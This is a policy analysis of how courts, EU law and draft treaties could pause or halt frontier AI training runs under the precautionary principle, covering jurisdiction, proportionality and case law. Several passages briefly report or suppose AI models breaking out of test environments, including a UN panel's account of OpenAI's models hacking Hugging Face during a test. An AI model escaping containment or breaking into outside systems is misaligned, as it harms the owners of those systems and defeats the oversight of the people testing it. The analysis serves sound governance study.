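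Some orders suggest that courts treat new activity more strictly than activity already under way. Ghana could keep its existing wells but not drill others, and the tuna countries could keep fishing up to their quotas but not beyond them. The pattern is not very reliable, though. Courts refused to stop the MOX plant and the pulp mills, which were new, but the ICJ told France to avoid further fallout from nuclear tests it had been running for years. Whether irreparable harm could occur before judgment seems to matter more. A bigger training run that had not begun would therefore be easier to stop than one in progress only if it was due to start soon.

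A promise can also take the place of an order. The British assurances helped defeat Ireland's request, and the French statements ended the nuclear cases. A country hosting a training run could promise that the developer would neither release the model nor move its weights until outside testers had reported. The promise would need to be specific to be convincing, because the seabed chamber found the general assurances in the NORI case insufficient.

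### Which court could hear a case about AI training

No international court has automatic jurisdiction over disputes about AI, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both countries have consented, directly or through a treaty.

The United States accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction in 1946 but withdrew in 1985, after the Court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels and the mining of its harbours. It has since left several agreements that other countries used to sue it, including a protocol on consular disputes in 2005 and a friendship treaty with Iran in 2018. It has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, so nobody could use Article 290 against it over a data centre. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which is not a court, can ask the United States for "precautionary measures" to protect people from serious and urgent harm, but the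 United States treats these requests as non-binding.

China has never accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and it usually opts out of treaty clauses that would send disputes there. But as a party to the Law of the Sea Convention, it has accepted compulsory procedures for many disputes about marine pollution. In 2006 it excluded some subjects from these procedures, including sea boundaries and military activities. Another country might therefore bring a case about a coastal data centre's discharges, but not about a model's ability to help make weapons. China refused to take part in the arbitration the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the 2016 award.

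Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty most relevant to the harm feared in the example. But the convention gives no court jurisdiction. Complaints under it go to the UN Security Council, where either country could use its veto.

A request would have a better chance if the data centre were in a third country. More than 70 states accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but many attach conditions. The United Kingdom requires six months' written notice of a claim, which is twice the length of the training run in the example. Suing a supplier instead of the host would also be difficult, because the ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a country that has not consented to its jurisdiction. A claim that the Netherlands was wrongly helping an American training run by exporting chip-making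 machines might fail for that reason.

### What the applicant could ask for

If a court appeared to have jurisdiction, the applicant could rely on the customary duty to prevent significant harm, although it is uncertain whether that duty extends from the environment to AI. Druzin and colleagues would add the right to life, but their argument supports a duty to regulate, so it offers weaker support for an order stopping one training run. A right to information and consultation would probably be the easiest to defend, because ITLOS protected a similar right in *MOX Plant* without resolving the scientific dispute. That right would most naturally support an order to share test results. The applicant could also argue for a brief pause in training, since consultation would be pointless once the run had finished.

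To show urgency, the applicant would need evidence that harm could occur before the final judgment. The test results alone might not be enough, because the host could promise to delay release. Evidence that the weights were easy to steal, or that the developer had already let a model out of its test environment, would help much more.

Even a strong request could fail because of the time a hearing takes. The quickest order in the table took 24 days, and Ireland had to wait two weeks after notifying the United Kingdom before it could request one. The whole process took 39 days, longer than the month of training left in the example. The foreign government might also learn of the test results late, if at all. It would do better to sue before the run began, though it would then have less evidence.

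The ICJ can act much faster in an emergency. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The Court issued an order the next day, but Arizona executed him within hours. In 2001 the Court held that its interim orders are legally binding and that the United States had broken this one. The Court had jurisdiction only because of the consular protocol that the United States later left. Nobody disputed that an execution would be irreversible, whereas judges would probably want longer to understand a disputed test of an AI model.

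As a partial solution, the courts' rules allow the president of the ICJ or ITLOS to ask the parties not to frustrate a later order, as happened in the NORI case 19 days before the order. In a case about training, the president could ask the host country to store the weights securely and pause the run until the hearing. The host might comply to avoid looking evasive, but such a request does not clearly bind it.

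An AI treaty could avoid several of these problems, though the United States and China would still have to join. Its members could accept a court's jurisdiction in advance and let a judge pause a training run for a few days while experts examined the model. They could also follow Article 290 by allowing orders to prevent serious harm to the public, so an applicant would not have to prove a threat to its own rights.

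## Proportionality, and the risks of halting

A court or agency that accepts the evidence against a training run still has to choose a remedy, and a halt is one of several. The "cost-effective" condition in Principle 15 helps a government choose between measures that protect people equally well, but it does not help decide whether a halt is worth its cost when only a halt would give enough protection. The EU has the fullest official guidance on that question.

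### The European Commission's five criteria

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out five criteria for measures that authorities take on incomplete evidence. It is non-binding guidance, but EU courts have since judged measures against it.

Proportionality means fitting the measure to the level of protection the authority has chosen, without aiming at zero risk. The authority should consider milder steps that would protect people equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. A total ban may be excessive in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others.

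The non-discrimination criterion requires authorities to treat comparable situations alike. A government could not easily defend halting one company's training run while letting a rival train an equally capable model by the same method. Under the consistency criterion, a measure should resemble those already taken in equivalent areas where the data are complete. For AI that might help with weapons, the obvious comparison is research on dangerous pathogens, which governments mostly allow under strict containment. A supporter of a halt would have to explain why a half-trained model needs harsher treatment, perhaps because a thief can copy its weights without anyone noticing.

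The authority must also compare the advantages and disadvantages of acting with those of not acting, including effects that can't be measured in money, and give health more weight than economic considerations. Finally, it must review the measure as the science develops. However, the Commission ties a measure's duration to the state of knowledge rather than to a date, so a measure may stay in force as long as the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The review requirement therefore gives AI developers little protection against an indefinite halt.

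The acceptable level of risk is a political choice, so a government could set one so strict that only a halt would meet it. The requirement to compare costs and the rule against aiming at zero risk are meant to prevent this, but they work only if judges enforce them.

### Neonicotinoids and fipronil

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. The growing plant absorbs them, and bees can pick them up from its nectar and pollen. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* found that ordinary levels of exposure could seriously affect honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess three of these insecticides by the end of the year. EFSA reported high risks from several uses, along with many gaps in the data.

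In May 2013 the Commission banned amateurs from using the three insecticides and banned most farm uses on about 100 crops, including maize and rapeseed. It still allowed greenhouse use and some spraying after flowering. Environmental groups had wanted a total ban.

Bayer and Syngenta sued, and Syngenta asked for at least €367.9 million in compensation. Both lost completely, as the General Court of the European Union reported in *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). Bayer appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

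Bayer argued that EFSA had worked too fast. The judges accepted that a slower assessment might have ruled out some risks, but they held that the Commission could put speed first and did not have to wait for Bayer to run new studies to fill the gaps.

EFSA had not assessed spraying on leaves. The judges still let the Commission restrict it, because spray falls on the soil and the roots can carry it into the plant, much as with treated seeds. They did not accept another suggested route through the plant, because the studies on both sides were weak. EU judges had earlier allowed a similar inference about the antibiotic bacitracin zinc.

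Bayer also complained that the Commission had relied on a four-point summary of an industry study to assess the economic effects. The judges replied that precise figures are usually impossible when the science is uncertain. A January 2013 note to the responsible commissioner showed that officials had compared the likely consequences of acting and not acting, and the judges found this sufficient. EU law requires the least restrictive of the suitable measures, but the judges asked only whether the Commission's choice was "manifestly inappropriate". A Bayer spokesperson, quoted in Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021), said the ruling seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche".

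That goes too far, because the Commission lost a similar case on the day of the 2018 ruling. In August 2013 it had restricted another insecticide, fipronil, to greenhouses and a few kinds of vegetable seed. The manufacturer BASF sued, and the General Court of the European Union annulled those restrictions because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The judges held that failing to do so breached the precautionary principle itself. A related ban on selling treated seeds survived only because BASF did not sell them and so could not challenge it.

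Under these rulings, a government that wanted to halt a training run would need a written comparison, made before the decision, of what losses the halt would cause, what might happen without it, and which milder measures were available. The comparison would not have to be a long economic study, and officials could probably prepare one in a few days for the half-trained model in the earlier example.

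### Compensation for a stopped project

A government that lawfully halts a project may still owe compensation. Many investment treaties let foreign companies seek it from the state through arbitration, and a foreign-owned AI developer might bring such a claim.

Eco Oro, a Canadian company, signed a concession contract in 2007 for a gold and silver deposit in Colombia. More than half the concession area lay in a *páramo*, a high-mountain ecosystem that stores water. Colombia banned mining in páramos in 2010 and mapped the boundary of this one in 2014. In 2016 its Constitutional Court struck down the exceptions to the ban, and Eco Oro began arbitration.

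IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) summarises the tribunal's decision on a Colombian mining ban. Most of the arbitrators held that Colombia had deprived Eco Oro of substantial rights but had not unlawfully expropriated the company, because it had acted in good faith to protect the environment. They called the precautionary principle "clearly relevant" to whether the ban was proportionate, since nobody knew how much damage mining would do.

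A different majority found that Colombia had nevertheless treated the company unfairly. Colombia had granted the concession knowing about the overlap, encouraged the project for years and never properly settled the boundary. The treaty's environmental exception allowed Colombia to restrict mining but did not excuse it from paying compensation. Philippe Sands, Colombia's appointee to the tribunal, dissented from the finding of unfair treatment.

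In July 2024 the tribunal awarded Eco Oro nothing. The company had not proved that it would have obtained an environmental licence if Colombia had treated it fairly, according to *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Paramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024) by Latham & Watkins, which represented Colombia. *Mining Company Seeks Annulment Of No-Damages ICSID Award Against Colombia* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Eco Oro has applied to have the award annulled as inconsistent.

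Precaution would therefore help a government defend the halt itself. It would help much less if the government had subsidised the data centre, approved the training run and then changed its mind without a clear reason. The government could reduce that danger by publishing the conditions for a halt before the run began. The developer would have to prove what an unfinished model would have earned, which would be especially hard if the model still needed approval for release.

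### Sunstein's objection

A halt can also endanger people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. A government that had to prevent every possible serious harm could not approve a new drug, which might have deadly side effects, or withhold it, because patients might die without it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear answers only because people notice some risks, especially vivid or new ones, and overlook others.

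After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants as a precaution. Electricity prices rose, and people used less power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident itself.

A rule that bans activities merely because they might do serious harm would forbid both finishing a training run and stopping it. Someone might use the finished model to make a weapon, but stopping might delay a vaccine or help a less careful developer take the lead. This objection defeats such a rule but not Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delaying protective measures.

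Sunstein kept a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. He accepted that a government may guard against the worst outcome when nobody can estimate the probabilities, as long as it considers the cost of its precautions and the new risks they create. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he added that it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible loss, because this keeps options open while people learn more.

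### When to choose the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when such caution is rational. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under three conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

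The half-trained model meets most of these conditions. Nobody can give a reliable probability of an attack, an engineered epidemic would be unacceptable, and the test results make the danger realistic. Whether governments care little about the lost gains depends on how long the halt lasts, since a month's delay would lose little but an indefinite halt might deprive millions of people of treatments. Halting could also end in the same epidemic if a less careful rival would soon train a similar model anyway, and maximin would then give no reason to prefer halting.

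Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein more directly. He requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. A government that acts whenever an expert can describe a possible disaster has set its standard of evidence too low to be useful. It would have to stop the training run because of the weapons risk, but also let it continue because another expert can describe a disaster in which a reckless rival wins the race.

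If the government instead requires specific evidence, the alarming test still counts, but the danger from a rival counts only if there is evidence that the rival is close behind and less careful. Among the precautions that pass, Steel would choose the least burdensome, which is similar to the EU's rule on the least restrictive measure. His reply is probably the most useful one for AI, because it holds supporters and opponents of a halt to the same standard.

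### The critics of AI precaution

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that precaution would slow economic growth, reduce AI's social benefits and weaken national security. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments let most new technology go ahead and deal with specific problems as they arise. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution can stifle innovation and serve as a cover for protectionism. It recommends rules for particular applications of models like ChatGPT rather than general rules for all of them.

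This advice suits many uses of AI. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice can do serious harm, but regulators can find the fault and order a correction. The advice is weaker when the first failure could kill millions, or when the harm occurs before the model is approved for any use, such as when it is stolen or escapes during testing.

There may be some middle ground. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* sets out a formal framework that reconciles weak versions of the two principles. It uses the framework to support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision, and to identify their limits.

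Defenders of precaution reply that the possible harm is large enough to outweigh the ordinary drawbacks of halting. Druzin and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice.

### An invented calculation

Suppose that better models would lead to medical advances that save 100,000 lives a year, and that a six-month halt would delay all of them by six months. The halt would then cost 50,000 lives. If a biological attack would kill 10 million people, the halt would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the probability of an attack by more than half a percentage point:

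50,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.005

If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, a halt would have to lower its probability by only about six in a million to justify its cost. This is why people who take extinction seriously will accept very large costs to prevent it. But nobody can measure a change that small, and a halt that helped a careless rival might raise the risk by more. The disagreement about extinction is therefore mainly about whether a halt would make people safer at all.

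The government must also compare the halt with milder measures. Suppose that the halt would lower the probability of an attack by one percentage point, saving 100,000 lives on average. A one-month delay for testing and better security would lower it by 0.8 points, saving 80,000, but would cause about 8,300 deaths by delaying medicine. After subtracting the deaths each option would cause, the halt would save about 50,000 lives and the shorter delay about 72,000, so the halt is much better than doing nothing but worse than the delay.

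The government might still choose the halt under the Commission's criteria, because the shorter delay gives slightly less protection. The government would then have to argue that the small gain in safety justified the much larger loss.

### Costs that are hard to undo

A halt would not stop some of the most useful scientific systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed far less computation to train than the largest language models. Science would lose whatever bigger general-purpose models could have added, and that loss is growing because such models are now used for a real share of scientific work.

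Countries that did not join a halt would gain an advantage, as the United States may in deep-sea mining, and so would any developer that secretly trained models in a participating country. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are. If no rival could match the halted model within a year, its developer would lose little from a three-month pause. If a rival were a few weeks behind, the pause might only change who trained the dangerous model.

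A halt could be politically difficult to end. Officials who let training resume would take the blame if a disaster followed, whereas nobody could identify the patients who had died because the halt delayed a treatment.

Resuming training could also be dangerous, because chip production and research on algorithms would probably continue during the halt. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could get about 1.7 times as much from the same computation after six months. The first training run after a halt could therefore be an unusually large step, with less warning of new abilities than several smaller runs would have given. Raising the permitted size of training runs gradually would be safer.

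A developer can resume a paused training run from its saved weights but cannot recall weights that thieves have copied. This difference strongly favours a short pause, especially when a test due within weeks could settle the matter. It favours a long halt less, because waiting can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before training resumes and so cannot benefit from it.

### Narrower measures

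| Measure | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Misuse by customers | Thieves could still take the weights |
| Tighter security | Theft | Does not stop misuse by customers |
| Extra tests during training | Abilities that develop gradually | Can miss a sudden jump |
| Cap on computation | Models much larger than any so far | Better algorithms weaken it |
| Halt to one run | A danger found in one model | Others may train a similar model |
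| Halt to all frontier training | A danger common to the largest models | Costs the most and is hardest to end |

Whether it is proportionate to delay release, pause the training run or stop it depends on how the government expects the harm to happen. If its only worry about the half-trained model is that customers will misuse it, delaying release would protect people just as well as stopping the run, so a halt would be excessive. If the weights are easy to steal, the government could pause the run until the developer has fixed its security. If the model has already broken out of its test environment and the developer cannot explain how, delaying release would not help, and stopping the run might be the only adequate response.

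To justify halting all frontier training, a government would have to show that milder measures would fail for every run it stopped. Even then, it could make exceptions, as the European Commission did when it let growers keep using neonicotinoids in greenhouses.

A cap on computation might better address the fear that much larger models will be unpredictable. Developers could keep improving their products, and researchers could keep studying models of a familiar size. But the cap would not cover a dangerous model below it, such as the half-trained one, so a government would still need the power to stop individual runs.

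## What existing AI agreements and treaty drafts would allow

No AI agreement that governments have signed gives anyone the power to stop a training run or cap its size. Several treaty drafts would create that power. Two would ban the largest runs regardless of test results, while a third would stop a run only after experts had found an unacceptable risk.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened for signature the first binding treaty on AI, a framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

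The Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments only to consider a ban, so a government that does so and decides against it has complied. According to the convention's explanatory report, each party judges for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It should consider a ban only if the risk is unacceptable, look at ways to reduce the risk, and set up a review so that it can lift the ban later. This is sensible guidance on proportionality, but it does not tell a government what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

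The word "uses" also leaves out most training. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover the 2026 tests in which models broke into outside systems, particularly if they exposed personal data, but it would not cover an ordinary training run. The convention does not apply to national defence.

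One duty does apply to unreleased models. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange information "as appropriate" about significant risks, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. The research exclusion does not remove this duty. A government that saw the alarming results from the half-trained model would therefore have some obligation to share them, which makes the information clause more useful in that case than the moratorium clause.

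Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in June 2026, after the EU ratified it in May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention records the EU's ratification but gives no date of entry into force. The United States signed in 2024, under President Biden, and China has not signed.

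### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is already law and gives regulators stronger powers, but these concern models on the market. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the European Commission can tell the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that refuses.

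The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission may learn of a training run before it ends. But the Act gives the Commission no power to stop the run, and a company that kept its model out of the EU would not have to comply.

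The European Commission published a voluntary AI code of practice in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to proceed with development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This is probably the closest thing in operation to a precautionary rule on training, although each developer judges the risks of its own model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

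### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

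Outside auditors could produce some of the evidence a government would need before ordering a halt. But hiring an auditor does not commit a company to stop training if the audit goes badly, and a voluntary accord gives officials no power to make the company stop.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November and wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A government could cite that principle to stop a training run if the developer could not show that it would keep control of the model. That would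 be a generous reading of the proposal, which does not yet have a text.

### Three treaty drafts

Several groups outside government have proposed treaties that would restrict training directly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), also work at MIRI, so the similarity between the two drafts is not independent support for either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and recommends a milder "conditional" treaty.

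| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for later training; worrying results in a smaller run | More than 10²⁴ operations | "Unacceptable risk" in a model above a computation threshold |
| Evidence about the model | None above the limits; monitoring results below them | None above the limit | Tests during development, possibly a safety case |
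| Who decides | A new agency with a 15-member council | A council that starts with the United States and China | National AI safety institutes; governments enforce |
| Duration | Unlimited for the ban; pauses last until the agency is satisfied | Until superintelligence is safe to develop, perhaps decades | No fixed period |
| Review | Conference every three years; the agency can change the limits | Members can change the limits | Repeated tests; institutes revise the threshold |
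| Burden of proof | Mostly on whoever wants to train | On whoever wants to train | Unclear when tests are inconclusive |

### Fixed limits in place of evidence

Neither MIRI draft would have allowed the half-trained model to start training, because frontier runs use far more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 with downloadable weights, took about four and five times that many, respectively.

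They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. This is precautionary reasoning, like the safety margins in fisheries, but the limit is based on judgement instead of measurement, and judgements differ widely. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for regulating models ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

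Article I of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, citing "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce" it. This is the closest any of the drafts comes to Principle 15, but the uncertainty is only about timing. The preamble states that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death, the point on which experts disagree most. Article I would therefore be of little help to a government that was unsure about that point.

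Under Article II, if a developer exceeds the limits without permission, members must also presume that it is trying to build superintelligence, even if it says it is designing medicines. The agency's council can exempt safe activities, such as medical technology, by a two-thirds vote. This structure has a precedent in the London Protocol's ban on dumping at sea.

A fixed limit also avoids arguments about disputed tests, and inspectors can enforce it by watching the chips. The same draft requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At their full rated speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach the ban:

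10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

A small group of unmonitored chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which governments must report a run in advance. Someone could therefore use them to break the reporting rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban with them would be slow.

Countries can agree to such a treaty without scientific proof because their consent is enough, as it was for the Arctic fishing agreement. Evidence matters more when members restrict trade with countries that have not signed. Under the draft, members would presume against selling AI chips to non-members, and those countries could challenge the restriction under WTO rules.

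### Pauses for smaller runs

The If Anyone Builds It draft uses evidence to regulate training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The government must send the agency the training code and let agency staff inspect the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may start, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol silence is not consent. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. If monitoring later reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

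This pause resembles a provisional measure under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, but the draft omits two of that article's four conditions, since the agency need not seek the missing information or review the pause within a reasonable time. The draft does not define "worrisome". It provides no court, so a government that objected to a long delay could appeal only to the agency's own director or council.

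The draft's emergency clause is better designed. The agency's director can lower the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves it. The agency could therefore act on early evidence without a temporary measure becoming permanent by default. An AI treaty with no fixed ban could use the same clause.

Leaving the treaty would be much harder than joining it. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. This would apply even to a government that left because it had come to believe the danger was exaggerated.

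### The conditional treaty's gap

The conditional treaty relies on tests of the particular model, so it fits the legal requirement for specific evidence much better. Scholefield and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes examine large models at intervals during training. The institutes would need to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they determined that it does, governments would have to ensure that development pauses.

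These two sentences do not cover the case that matters most here. The institutes might be neither convinced that the half-trained model's risk is acceptable nor able to determine that it is unacceptable. The first sentence suggests that the run should stop, while the second makes a pause depend on a finding of danger. A precautionary clause would settle this. It could, for example, require a run to pause for up to 60 days if specific test results suggest a serious danger that the institutes cannot yet assess.

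The gap reflects a disagreement about the burden of proof among the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. If developers had to prove safety completely, the conditional treaty would in practice be a ban.

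The treaty would also need to state how a pause ends. One proposal in the review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would prohibit development above an unacceptable level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. That would give developers a goal, but someone would still have to decide which mechanisms are adequate.

### Force against non-members

Article XII of the If Anyone Builds It draft allows members to use force. If there is credible evidence that any country, including one that never signed, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to, a member may sabotage the project, seize chips or destroy hardware by military action. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

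Because of the presumption in Article II, evidence of an oversized training run could be enough to justify force, even if nobody knew what the model could do. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. Members also cannot agree among themselves to remove another country's legal protection against force. Precaution may justify an inspection or a pause on weak evidence, but it does not justify bombing a data centre because a training run there exceeds the size limit.

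### The calls for prohibition in September 2026

The political debate intensified sharply when world leaders met at the UN in September 2026. On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief about how OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), the brief warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that countries should co-operate and agree on common testing standards.

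*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He welcomed the declaration but wanted binding measures, including licences before both development and release, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves itself). This halt would be narrower than the MIRI bans. But Aguirre also wants companies to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable, which hardly any frontier developer could honestly do today.

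Others wanted a complete ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti argued against waiting for "another warning shot". In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, pointed out that governments have managed global risks before, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Their examples show that rivals can agree on controls, but they are weaker precedents for acting on uncertain evidence because nobody doubted what nuclear weapons could do.

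Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein reports that he compared the warnings about AI to predictions that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. A bad prediction about the climate is weak evidence against warnings about AI, and the UN panel was responding to an incident that had happened. But his objection to international control does not depend on the science, so better test results might not change his mind. He signed the White House accord a week later, which suggests that he objects less to safety measures than to other countries having a say in them.

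Some researchers who want more oversight also doubt that a treaty is feasible. Scholefield and colleagues cite critics who point to rivalry between the major powers and slow ratification, and who would rather strengthen existing institutions and non-binding agreements. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, imposing costs on industry, and risking the exposure of secrets during inspections. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%.

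The benefit of a halt depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.
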